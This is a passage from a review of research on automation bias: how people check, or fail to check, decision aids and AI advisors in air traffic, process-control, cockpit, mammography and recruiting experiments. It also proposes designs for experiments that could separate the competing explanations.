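This explanation also doesn't easily account for the shrinking gap in the air traffic experiment. A student who began with no idea of the aid's reliability, and learned only from its record, would have expected an error rate of at least 14% just before the first failure. She would have expected about 9% just before the second, because she had seen many more correct alerts. She should therefore have relied on the aid more, despite having seen it fail. A student would have become more careful only if she had started with a good deal of trust in the aid.

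A failure may also change some people's beliefs more than others'. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) predicts that a failure will lower a person's trust more if she does the task successfully herself. If that is right, people who handled the first failure well will become more cautious than those who handled it badly.

Being surprised by a failure is different from misjudging how often failures happen. An operator may know that a warning system fails once in a thousand cases and still never have imagined it reporting a fault in the wrong engine. If surprise is the main problem, a vivid demonstration should help even if she also learns that such failures are extremely rare. It should help only with the kind of failure it shows, so seeing the system fail to give a warning wouldn't prepare her for wrong advice. An employer who relied on first failures to train staff would then have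 to wait for one of each kind.

Surprise doesn't seem to fully explain why people miss the first failure. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's study knew that the aid would miss some conflicts, and the aided group was still slow to notice the first one the aid missed. Many drivers in Volvo's study had watched training videos explaining that the car couldn't detect objects, with no clear benefit. But people can know that a failure is possible without expecting it at that moment, and neither study compared people who had seen the failure with people who had only heard about it.

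Lack of practice should mostly affect what people do after they notice a failure. An operator who hasn't adjusted a pump for months may see at once that the controller has stopped but still take a long time to get the pressure right. Experiments that record only the total time until a correct response combine this delay with the time taken to notice. In the air traffic task, however, noticing was also a skill. By the time the aid first failed, the students working by hand had already found several pairs, while the aided students were searching alone for the first time in the session.

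Some results suggest that practice doesn't fully explain the difference between first and later failures. Rovira and colleagues' participants had done the task by hand before they used the automation, so they weren't beginners when it first failed. But a period of manual monitoring improved detection in the adaptive-allocation experiment, and people who improve after a failure may also have benefited from briefly doing the task by hand.

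### Whether the effect comes back

If a machine fails once and then works perfectly for ten years, people have a long time to relax again. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes after a fault. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or partly with automatic controllers. According to a summary by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, trust and performance rose as participants became familiar with the plant. Trust fell considerably after a fault, then recovered slowly over later trials.

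In the 1994 paper, Lee and Moray also considered people's confidence in their own ability. People tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. After a fault, a confident operator could therefore take over, while a less confident one could leave automatic control on despite trusting it less than before.

Slow recovery of this kind can give very different results from the checking rule, which counts successes and failures. Suppose each correct trial restores a tenth of the trust still missing. Half of the loss is recovered after seven trials and 90% after 22, no matter how long the machine had worked before the fault. A person who counted every case would take longer to return to her old estimate if the fault came after a long clean record than if it came after a short one.

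In the studies reviewed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, failures changed trust more than successes did. Trust can still recover if the machine is reliable enough. For example, if each failure lowered trust by ten points and each success raised it by one, trust would rise over time in any machine that was right more than about 91% of the time. With a 99% reliable machine, the average run of correct cases between failures would raise trust by about ten times as much as one failure lowered it.

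Studies disagree about how trust responds to failures. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, average trust in a car's signals rose from 4.75 to 5.32 while the signals worked, then fell to 4.04 after malfunctions. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe another pedestrian study in which trust dropped sharply after incorrect information but recovered directly afterwards. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a 2025 experiment, trust fell during a block without errors and rose after a failure. That result surprised the researchers and suggests that a failure doesn't always make people more suspicious.

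It is also unclear whether an early failure harms trust more than a late one. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving study, cites one earlier study that found late failures worse and another that found the opposite, and says differences in method probably explain the contradiction. In the study that found late failures worse, participants were asked about trust only at the end, when a late failure would have been fresher in their minds.

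For safety, it matters whether people's monitoring follows the same course as their trust. *How Can I Trust You?* hypothesises that drivers will monitor more immediately after a failure, then gradually less as the automation works again. If so, the name "first-failure effect" would be misleading, because people would deal badly with any failure that followed a long enough run of successes. An operator who met her second failure five years after her first would do little better than a new colleague meeting her first.

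The air traffic experiment is weak evidence against a quick return of complacency. More than an hour passed between the two failures, and the aid caught at least fourteen pairs in that time, far more than before the first failure. Yet the aided students were only slightly slower than those working by hand the second time. However, an hour is much shorter than the years between failures in many workplaces, and fatigue may have slowed the students working by hand, hiding a larger difference.

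### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could test the explanations with six groups that do the same task for the same time and meet an identical failure at the same late point. Before that failure, the groups would differ in only one respect. The table shows the result we would expect under each explanation, compared with a group that has had no earlier failure and no special preparation.

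| What happens before the test failure | If beliefs matter | If surprise matters | If practice matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure shortly before | Better | Better | Slightly better |
| One failure early on, then a long clean run | Little or no better | Better | Slightly better |
| A statement that failures are fairly common, with no description of one | Better | No better | No better |
| A recording of the failure, with a statement that it is extremely rare | No better | Better | No better |
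| Practice at finding and correcting faults by hand | No better | No better | Better |

The researcher would have to tell people who missed the earlier failure about it, because otherwise the study would compare people who knew about it with people who didn't. Some participants should meet a different kind of failure the first time, to show whether any benefit carries over. The researcher should also record where people look, and measure how long they take to notice the failure separately from how long they take to correct it. If the benefit comes from practice, people with practice should mainly correct the failure faster.

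The main difficulty is the number of people needed. At about 93 people per group, as in the earlier calculation for single-failure experiments, all six groups would need nearly 560. That is far more than in any experiment described so far, but each person would be needed for only an hour or two. A smaller first experiment could include only the unprepared group and the two groups that meet an earlier failure, with about 280 people. It could show whether there is a first-failure effect at all and whether a clean run brings it back, which would be worth knowing before running all six groups to find out why.

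## Wrong advice in process-control and cockpit simulators

To study whether people check a machine's advice, and whether checking protects them, researchers need to know exactly which information would expose a mistake. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and others at the Berlin Institute of Technology met this condition in a series of experiments with a simulated life-support plant called AutoCAMS.

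### A life-support plant with a diagnostic aid

AutoCAMS simulates the equipment that keeps the air breathable in a remote space capsule. Its five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and run by themselves until something breaks. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a version with nine possible faults, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor.

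When a fault occurs, an alarm turns red and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as an oxygen valve stuck open. The operator then sends a repair order and controls the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. The alarm turns green if the diagnosis was right. Otherwise it stays red, and she has to keep the plant stable while she looks for the real cause. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking the aid competes with other work.

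The simulation hides the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs until the operator clicks on them, then shows each one for ten seconds. It logs every click. Each fault produces its own pattern of readings, so the researchers could work out which readings an operator needs to confirm a diagnosis. Confirming a simple fault takes two readings, and a harder one takes three or four. The hardest faults take two readings plus two trial adjustments to see how the plant responds.

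The researchers measure checking as the share of these necessary steps that an operator completes before she sends the repair order. An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. They score her whether the aid's diagnosis is right or wrong, so they can see that she is checking too little before the aid has made any mistake. In the gauge experiments, researchers mostly had to infer poor checking from missed failures.

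The score measures how completely someone checked, but not whether the check was worth making, which was Moray's question. Suppose a full check takes ten seconds and a wrong repair wastes sixty. Checking would then save time overall only if the aid were wrong more than one time in six, and it was wrong far less often. But the researchers had told participants to check every diagnosis, and in a real capsule a wrong repair could have much worse consequences than a lost minute.

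### How often people accepted a wrong diagnosis

In these experiments, the aid diagnosed a run of faults correctly and then got one wrong. The share of people who accepted the first wrong diagnosis varied widely. It was 21% in a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, according to Manzey and colleagues. It was 74% (17 of the 23 people whose data they analysed) in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008). In the 2012 paper's two experiments, it was 43% (18 of 42) and 20% (9 of 44).

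The experiment with 42 people also had a comparison group of another 14 who did the same work without the aid. All were engineering students who had trained for a day and passed a test. Only one of the 14 misdiagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong, so that fault wasn't unusually hard.

Over the whole session, however, people did better with the aid. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly. People with the aid got nearly all of the 18 right and averaged about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each. People working by hand were right about 91% of the time and averaged about 1.7 wrong diagnoses. If people always accepted 43% of the aid's mistakes, the aid would reduce wrong diagnoses as long as it was right more than about 79% of the time. Other researchers have estimated a slightly lower threshold, 70% to 75%, for alarms and similar aids.

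It isn't clear why the shares differ so much, since the plant and the participants were similar. In the experiment where 74% accepted the wrong diagnosis, participants opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average. In the experiment where 43% accepted it, participants completed 93.5% of the necessary steps. The measures aren't identical, because a reading can be useful without being necessary, but the gap suggests that people checked less in the experiment with more errors.

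### Opening the right data without noticing the error

Bahner and colleagues found that people who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had been checking its advice less beforehand. On the first nine faults, which the aid handled correctly, these people opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected the wrong diagnosis opened 89%. We would expect this difference if people accept wrong advice because they don't check it.

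But about a fifth of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it. In the experiment with 42 aided people, 11 of the 18 who accepted it had done so. People in that experiment who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it. Both groups spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the people who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace.

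The people who slowed down probably did so because they had noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, so this doesn't mean that looking longer would have saved the others.

The researchers ran another experiment, with 88 engineering students, to find out what people had taken in. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) was the first paper to report it. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis,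 only four couldn't recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They suggest that people kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to the results, as Bainbridge had warned could happen when operators log readings. But the students answered the questions after deciding, so a student might have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis she had just accepted.

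Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. So in this experiment, people very rarely trusted the machine over evidence they knew about. That may depend on the task, since the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. People have more reason to defer to the machine when the evidence is harder to interpret.

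The results also show a weakness of the checking score. The four students who couldn't report the readings would get perfect scores. Requiring people to open the data before accepting a diagnosis would not have helped these students, because they had already opened it.

### What people learn from meeting a failure in training

People may check an aid better after seeing it fail. In a 2006 study that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that it might fail, but they didn't look at the plant any more often while the alarm was off.

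Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure. For half of their participants, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults. To make sure people noticed, the experimenters asked them to record every fault and told them afterwards how well they had done. The other half trained with a perfect aid but received the same warning that it could fail. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

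| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the alarm was off | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| People who overlooked the first missed alarm in the test | 18% | 80% |
| People who overlooked the second missed alarm in the test | 18% | 22% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the difference at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), and it is some of the clearest evidence for a first-failure effect. The people who had received only a warning did much better at the second missed alarm, while the others stayed the same, so practice or fatigue during the test can't easily explain the improvement. People seem to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as from two in training.

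Encountering missed alarms did not make people check the diagnoses more. The two groups opened about the same share of the relevant readings, and a similar number in each accepted the wrong diagnosis. By then, most people in both groups had discovered at least one fault that the aid had missed, yet 74% of them accepted its diagnosis of the next one.

Bahner and colleagues suggest this happens because people judge the alarm and the diagnosis separately, although the same aid provides both. People learn from a missed alarm that the plant may be in trouble when the aid is silent, but not that the aid's diagnoses may be wrong. The two kinds of failure also call for different behaviour. An operator can catch a missed alarm only by looking around the plant when nothing seems wrong, and a wrong diagnosis only by opening particular readings after an alarm.

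Judging the functions separately can be sensible, because a system might be poor at detecting faults but excellent at identifying their causes. Foroughi's participants made the opposite mistake and treated displays alike even though some were more reliable than others. But if the alarm and the diagnosis depend on the same sensors or software, a failure of one should reduce confidence in the other at least a little. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function, since experience with one kind of failure doesn't seem to carry over to others.

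The experiment with 88 students tested whether one wrong diagnosis has a lasting effect. Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | Accepted it, with no earlier wrong diagnosis | Accepted it, after an earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
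| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference suggests another first-failure effect, but it is based on only eleven errors. Manzey and colleagues report it as significant (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test gives a borderline p of about 0.05. Nearly all of the benefit came from the groups with a short run of correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, people who had seen an earlier failure accepted the final one almost as often as people who hadn't.

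The checking scores look more encouraging. In the longer sessions, people who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start completed 97.4% of the necessary steps, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference didn't shrink significantly over time. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered. People may therefore keep checking even after they trust the machine again. But the session lasted only two hours, and there were too few errors to show whether checking still protected anyone by the end.

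The experiment gave no evidence that people are more likely to accept wrong advice after a longer run of correct advice. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, more accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones than after 20, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Pilots and false warnings

While the AutoCAMS participants were students who had known the plant for a few days, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in flight simulators. In a 1992 study, crews had conflicting information about which engine to shut down. Some had an electronic checklist that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. These crews shut down the wrong engine more often than crews with a paper checklist, and discussed less of the available information before deciding.

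In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot shut down the engine. Most of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire, although there hadn't been any.

A pilot might reasonably act on a single, uncertain fire warning, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while ignoring a real fire could be fatal. But the false memories suggest that many of these pilots didn't realise they were relying on the warning alone. Like the students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, they may have failed to take in the evidence at the time, or may have changed their memory of it afterwards.

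Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 student volunteers to fly a basic simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the aided students' response rate was far lower than that of the students who relied only on the flight instruments. The aided students overlooked events that the aid didn't flag, and some followed its advice even when the instruments contradicted it.

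Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots flying into icing conditions. Wrong advice is particularly dangerous there because ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two call for largely opposite responses. As Manzey and colleagues describe the study, one aid told pilots where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. When the information was accurate, both aids helped pilots make more correct decisions than they did unaided. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than they did unaided, mainly because they followed the aid even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. The aid that also recommended a response did more harm when it was wrong.

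These studies show that professional experience doesn't prevent people from acting on wrong advice. We can't tell from them how often pilots would do so on real flights, because the experimenters arranged for the automation to be wrong in situations where the mistake would matter.

### What made people less likely to follow wrong advice

Telling people to check has not been enough. All the participants in the two 2012 experiments knew that the aid was imperfect and were told to check its diagnoses before starting a repair. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That probably understates the value of training, since people who encounter wrong diagnoses in training check later ones more carefully. The AutoCAMS instructions were also very general, and more specific instructions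 helped in Bowden's air traffic experiment.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were about as prone to these errors as people working alone. If two people each had a 43% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis and decided independently, both would accept it only 18% of the time. The crews can't have been checking independently, or they would have done much better than individuals. One person may assume the other has checked, or both may form their opinion from the same warning.

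Holding people accountable for being right had more effect. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors with an automated aid. This fits the checking rule, because accountability makes the person who decides whether to check bear some of the loss from an uncaught error.

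The results with professional pilots were less clear. In Mosier's 1998 study, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professional pilots already have to answer for their decisions, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

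It can also help to show how confident a system is in each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a decision aid for icing and told some of them only how reliable it was overall. Others could see its confidence change during the flight, and they were better at judging when to follow it. A pilot who can see the aid's confidence can focus her limited time on the doubtful cases, which she couldn't pick out if she knew only that the aid was right 80% of the time.

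The benefit of displaying an aid's confidence depends on the rating being lower when the advice is wrong. If a sensor gives a false but plausible reading, the aid may show a high rating for wrong advice. A pilot who uses the display to decide what to check would then leave that advice unchecked.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Designers can also choose how much of the job an aid does, which researchers call the *degree of automation*. In the experiment with 42 aided people, one version of the AutoCAMS aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the operator approved. Wickens suggests that a highly automated system helps more when it works but does more harm when it fails.

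The main evidence for this "lumberjack" effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues of studies that varied the degree of automation. As Wickens summarises it, people with more automation performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They also had less *situation awareness*, or knowledge of what was happening. He acknowledges that the loss of awareness was small and that its correlation with the degree of automation doesn't prove causation.

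Wickens also describes an experiment in which people used three camera views to move a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some had no automation, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice and six trials with correct guidance, the guidance used the wrong coordinates and led the arm into a table. A separate warning that the arm was close to an obstacle also failed.

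People with the autopilot were faster and more accurate while the guidance was correct, but they did worst when it was wrong. Those who steered along the line themselves got some of the benefit, and their performance dropped little when the guidance failed. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern. But people who are already steering can correct the arm immediately, while people using an autopilot have to notice the problem and then take over. The autopilot group's worse result could therefore come from poorer monitoring, a slower takeover or both.

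The results of the AutoCAMS experiment were more mixed. The wrong diagnosis was accepted by 43% of people when the aid only diagnosed, 50% when it also listed the steps to take and 36% when it carried them out. Acceptance didn't consistently rise with more automation, but each figure comes from only 14 people. The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 73% for the version that listed the steps and 16% to 61% for the one that carried them out, so a large difference between the two in either direction is possible.

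All three versions also gave the same diagnosis, so they differed only in what happened afterwards. For the most complicated faults, people with the most automated version did less of the necessary checking, mostly because they skipped the trial adjustments to the plant. When the researchers later removed the aid, these people became slightly worse than before at keeping oxygen within its limits, while people with the other versions improved. Those who had used the most automated version were still good at identifying faults, which the aid had left them to confirm, but had lost some skill at the work it had done for them.

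Most of this evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the expected trade-off among operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, so they questioned whether the lumberjack effect also occurs in complex professional work. Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment had not properly tested their claim.

A proper test would have to show that more automation improved routine performance, then compare how people handled the same failure with more and less automation. If the automation didn't help with routine work, there would be no benefit to weigh against any harm when it failed. To conclude that the level of automation made no difference, a researcher would also need enough operators to rule out a difference that mattered, which is difficult because professional operators are scarce.

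Both sides could be right if the effect depends on how much raw information people can see. Wickens reports experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with another. People resolved fewer conflicts at this first failure. The drop was much smaller for those who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see where the recommended manoeuvre would lead.

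A nuclear control room gives its operators a lot of raw information, so more automation may do less harm there than in a laboratory task that shows very little. The air traffic experiments don't settle this. They didn't test the extra display with a less automated aid, so they can't show whether the display removes the additional harm from high automation or just helps people deal with failures at any level of automation.

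## Experiments with AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers or recommendations a person may accept, check or reject. Researchers have tested such systems with radiologists, other doctors, recruiters and paid volunteers, and many have concluded that people rely on them too much. That conclusion is broader than the claim that people check a reliable advisor less and so miss its rare errors. Testing the narrower claim requires varying the AI's accuracy, measuring how much people check, and having the AI make a rare error after a long run of correct answers. Most experiments with AI advisors do only one or two of these things.

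### Computer marks on mammograms

Some early evidence comes from breast screening, in which readers check mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancerous, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. One program had marked about 90% of cancers in earlier evaluations, but it put about two marks on each case, so most were false alarms.

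Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what mammogram readers do when a CAD program misses a cancer. They selected 60 cases, including 30 cancers, so that the program missed 20 of the cancers. It marked only the wrong areas in 11 of these and nothing in the other 9. Twenty readers judged the cases with the program's help. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them it would do much worse this time. Another 19 readers later judged the same cases without it.

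| Share of cases that readers recalled | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 6% | 12% |

Readers found 46% of the unmarked cancers without the program but only 21% with it. After a panel of experienced readers reviewed the cancers, Alberdi's team concluded that six were probably invisible on the films. Leaving these out changes the figures to 54% and 33%.

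Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways besides the program. Readers with the program recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when it had marked the cancer correctly. They may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Signal detection theory allows a rough check because it treats a reader's ability to distinguish cancers from normal cases separately from her readiness to report a cancer. If the readers with the program were as able as the others and only more reluctant, their lower rate of false alarms implies that they would have found about 55% of the wrongly marked cancers and 32% of the unmarked ones. They actually found 53% and 21%. Reluctance could therefore explain nearly all of the drop for wrongly marked cancers and more than half of the drop for unmarked ones, although the lack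 of marks may itself have made readers reluctant.

These readers had reason to find a lack of marks reassuring. In the earlier trial, a third of all cases were cancers, but only about one in seven unmarked cases was. In the new set, one in three unmarked cases was a cancer. Some readers don't seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

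The experiment didn't measure checking, and the program's errors were common. But later experiments have found a similar pattern. According to *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of computer prompts affects the search for rare cancers, people miss fewer cancers than they would without the system when a prompt is right, but more when it fails.

Radiologists may also interpret an all-clear differently from an alarm. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from an aid's result and its false-alarm rate. They took the rate into account when the aid reported a cancer but not when it reported none. Ignoring the rate after an all-clear may do little harm, because the chance of cancer then depends more on how often the aid misses cancers.

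### Screening when cancer is rare

In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The best evidence from this setting comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

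The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds and include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 18%. Readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

So even if readers checked less because they trusted the AI, screening as a whole doesn't seem to have become less safe. MASAI compared two complete ways of reading mammograms, so it can't show whether readers became worse at catching the cancers that the AI missed. They might have, and the AI's extra detections might have more than made up for it. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

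Smaller experiments have directly tested how readers respond to wrong advice. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, the AI gave ten correct suggestions, then got 12 of the next 40 wrong. Readers were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions are a very short record, after which someone who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy would still expect it to be wrong about 8% of the time.

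Experience seems to protect some readers from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. There were apparently only three readers at each level of experience, so the difference may be due more to the individuals than to their experience. The result also concerns false alarms, which are easier to examine than a cancer or an aneurysm that the AI has left unmarked.

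*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammogram readings in which either an AI or a person gave the first opinion and a second reader could overturn it. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers may have found these false alarms easier to overturn than a colleague's mistakes. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found.

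AI may also affect how well people later perform without it. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy that Sánchez describes, AI helped doctors find precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients, up from 40.4%. But another study found that after doctors had begun using AI routinely, they found growths in only 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before. They may have lost skill or become less attentive, but the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the clinics could also have contributed.

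### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known experiment that varied an AI's accuracy. For this field experiment, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

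Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and their instructions stated how accurate it was. They began with twelve practice applications, eight of them with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The other 32 applications counted towards a bonus, and recruiters got no feedback on them. The website recorded how long recruiters spent on each application and how often they clicked to see more of it.

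The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI did worse than those with the 75% accurate one because they put in less effort. The evidence that their decisions were worse is weak. The one-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

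The evidence on effort is stronger, but it fits the paper's title less well than it seems to. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% accurate AI spent ten seconds longer. People seem to have looked harder when they knew the AI was less accurate, as the checking rule predicts, but the more accurate AI didn't make them look less hard than they would have without AI. The number of clicks didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, so the extra time may have gone more into thinking about disagreements with the AI than into opening new information.

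In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) pointed out that recruiters in the experiment could have scored 85% by accepting everything the better AI recommended. They scored about 74% because they rejected so many correct recommendations, so by this measure they relied too much on their own opinions. He also noted that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. They said the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The wording might have changed people's behaviour more than the percentages did. Collins doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he was more optimistic about the difference in time.

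Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why a better AI could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can either rely on the AI's signal or investigate, at a cost of C, and find out the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so she investigates only if her chance of being wrong after seeing the signal is greater than C. Suppose C is 0.1. With a useless AI, she investigates every applicant and makes no mistakes. As the AI improves, she becomes more than 90% sure about more of the applicants and stops investigating them, including the few the AI gets wrong. With a perfect AI, she investigates nobody and again makes no mistakes. Her accuracy therefore falls at first and later rises again.

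The recruiter in this model is following a version of the checking rule, so she isn't careless. But the model assumes that effort always reveals the right answer, whereas real recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. If effort is that unreliable, much less accuracy is lost when a better AI leads recruiters to make less effort.

The recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than the group without AI in the first half of the scored task, and about 8 seconds longer in the second half. Their accuracy advantage stayed about the same. They may have become more efficient, or they may have grown tired of looking closely at applications when nobody told them whether it was helping.

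### First impressions of an AI

People might watch an AI more closely if it makes mistakes at the start. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 paid volunteers. Each volunteer checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, comparing them with the original tables. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control which ones were wrong. The first three figures were all correct for half of the volunteers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

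The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how well people judged the other seven. Each group had nearly 1,400 people, so this null result is much more informative than one from a typical simulator study. The result is surprising if people learn from an AI's record. Someone who started with no idea of the AI's accuracy would expect it to be wrong 80% of the time after three known errors, and only 20% of the time after three known successes.

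But the volunteers may not have known about the AI's errors. Beck and colleagues do not report telling them whether each judgement was right, so a wrong suggestion could affect only those who noticed it. The volunteers may also have looked up each figure in the table as instructed, so their opinion of the AI would hardly matter. The result is therefore weak evidence against the first-failure effect, especially because neither group used an AI that was nearly always right.

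Volunteers' attitudes to AI and automation did predict their performance. Among the roughly 1,230 who had completed a survey a week before the task, those with less favourable views judged the suggestions more accurately. Because the survey came first, performance in the task can't have caused these attitudes, as it could have when researchers measured trust during or after an experiment. However, the sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism improves accuracy when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, but would probably reduce it if only one in a hundred were.

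The next table shows how far the main experiments meet the three requirements for testing the claim about rare errors.

| Experiment | Varied the AI's accuracy | Measured checking | How often the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | No, compared it with no aid | No | On 20 of 30 cancers |
| MASAI trial | No, compared it with standard reading | Only total workload | Not separated from readers' errors |
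| Dell’Acqua | Yes | Time and clicks | 25%, 15% or almost never |
| Beck and colleagues | Only in the first three cases | Time | In 4 of the last 7 cases |

None of these experiments placed a rare error after a long run of correct advice. Dell'Acqua came closest with the almost perfect AI, but its recommendations were all correct, so the recruiters had no errors to catch. Adding one would have been easy, since at 20 seconds per application, an AI could give 200 correct recommendations and then a wrong one in little more than an hour.

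### Errors in fluent answers

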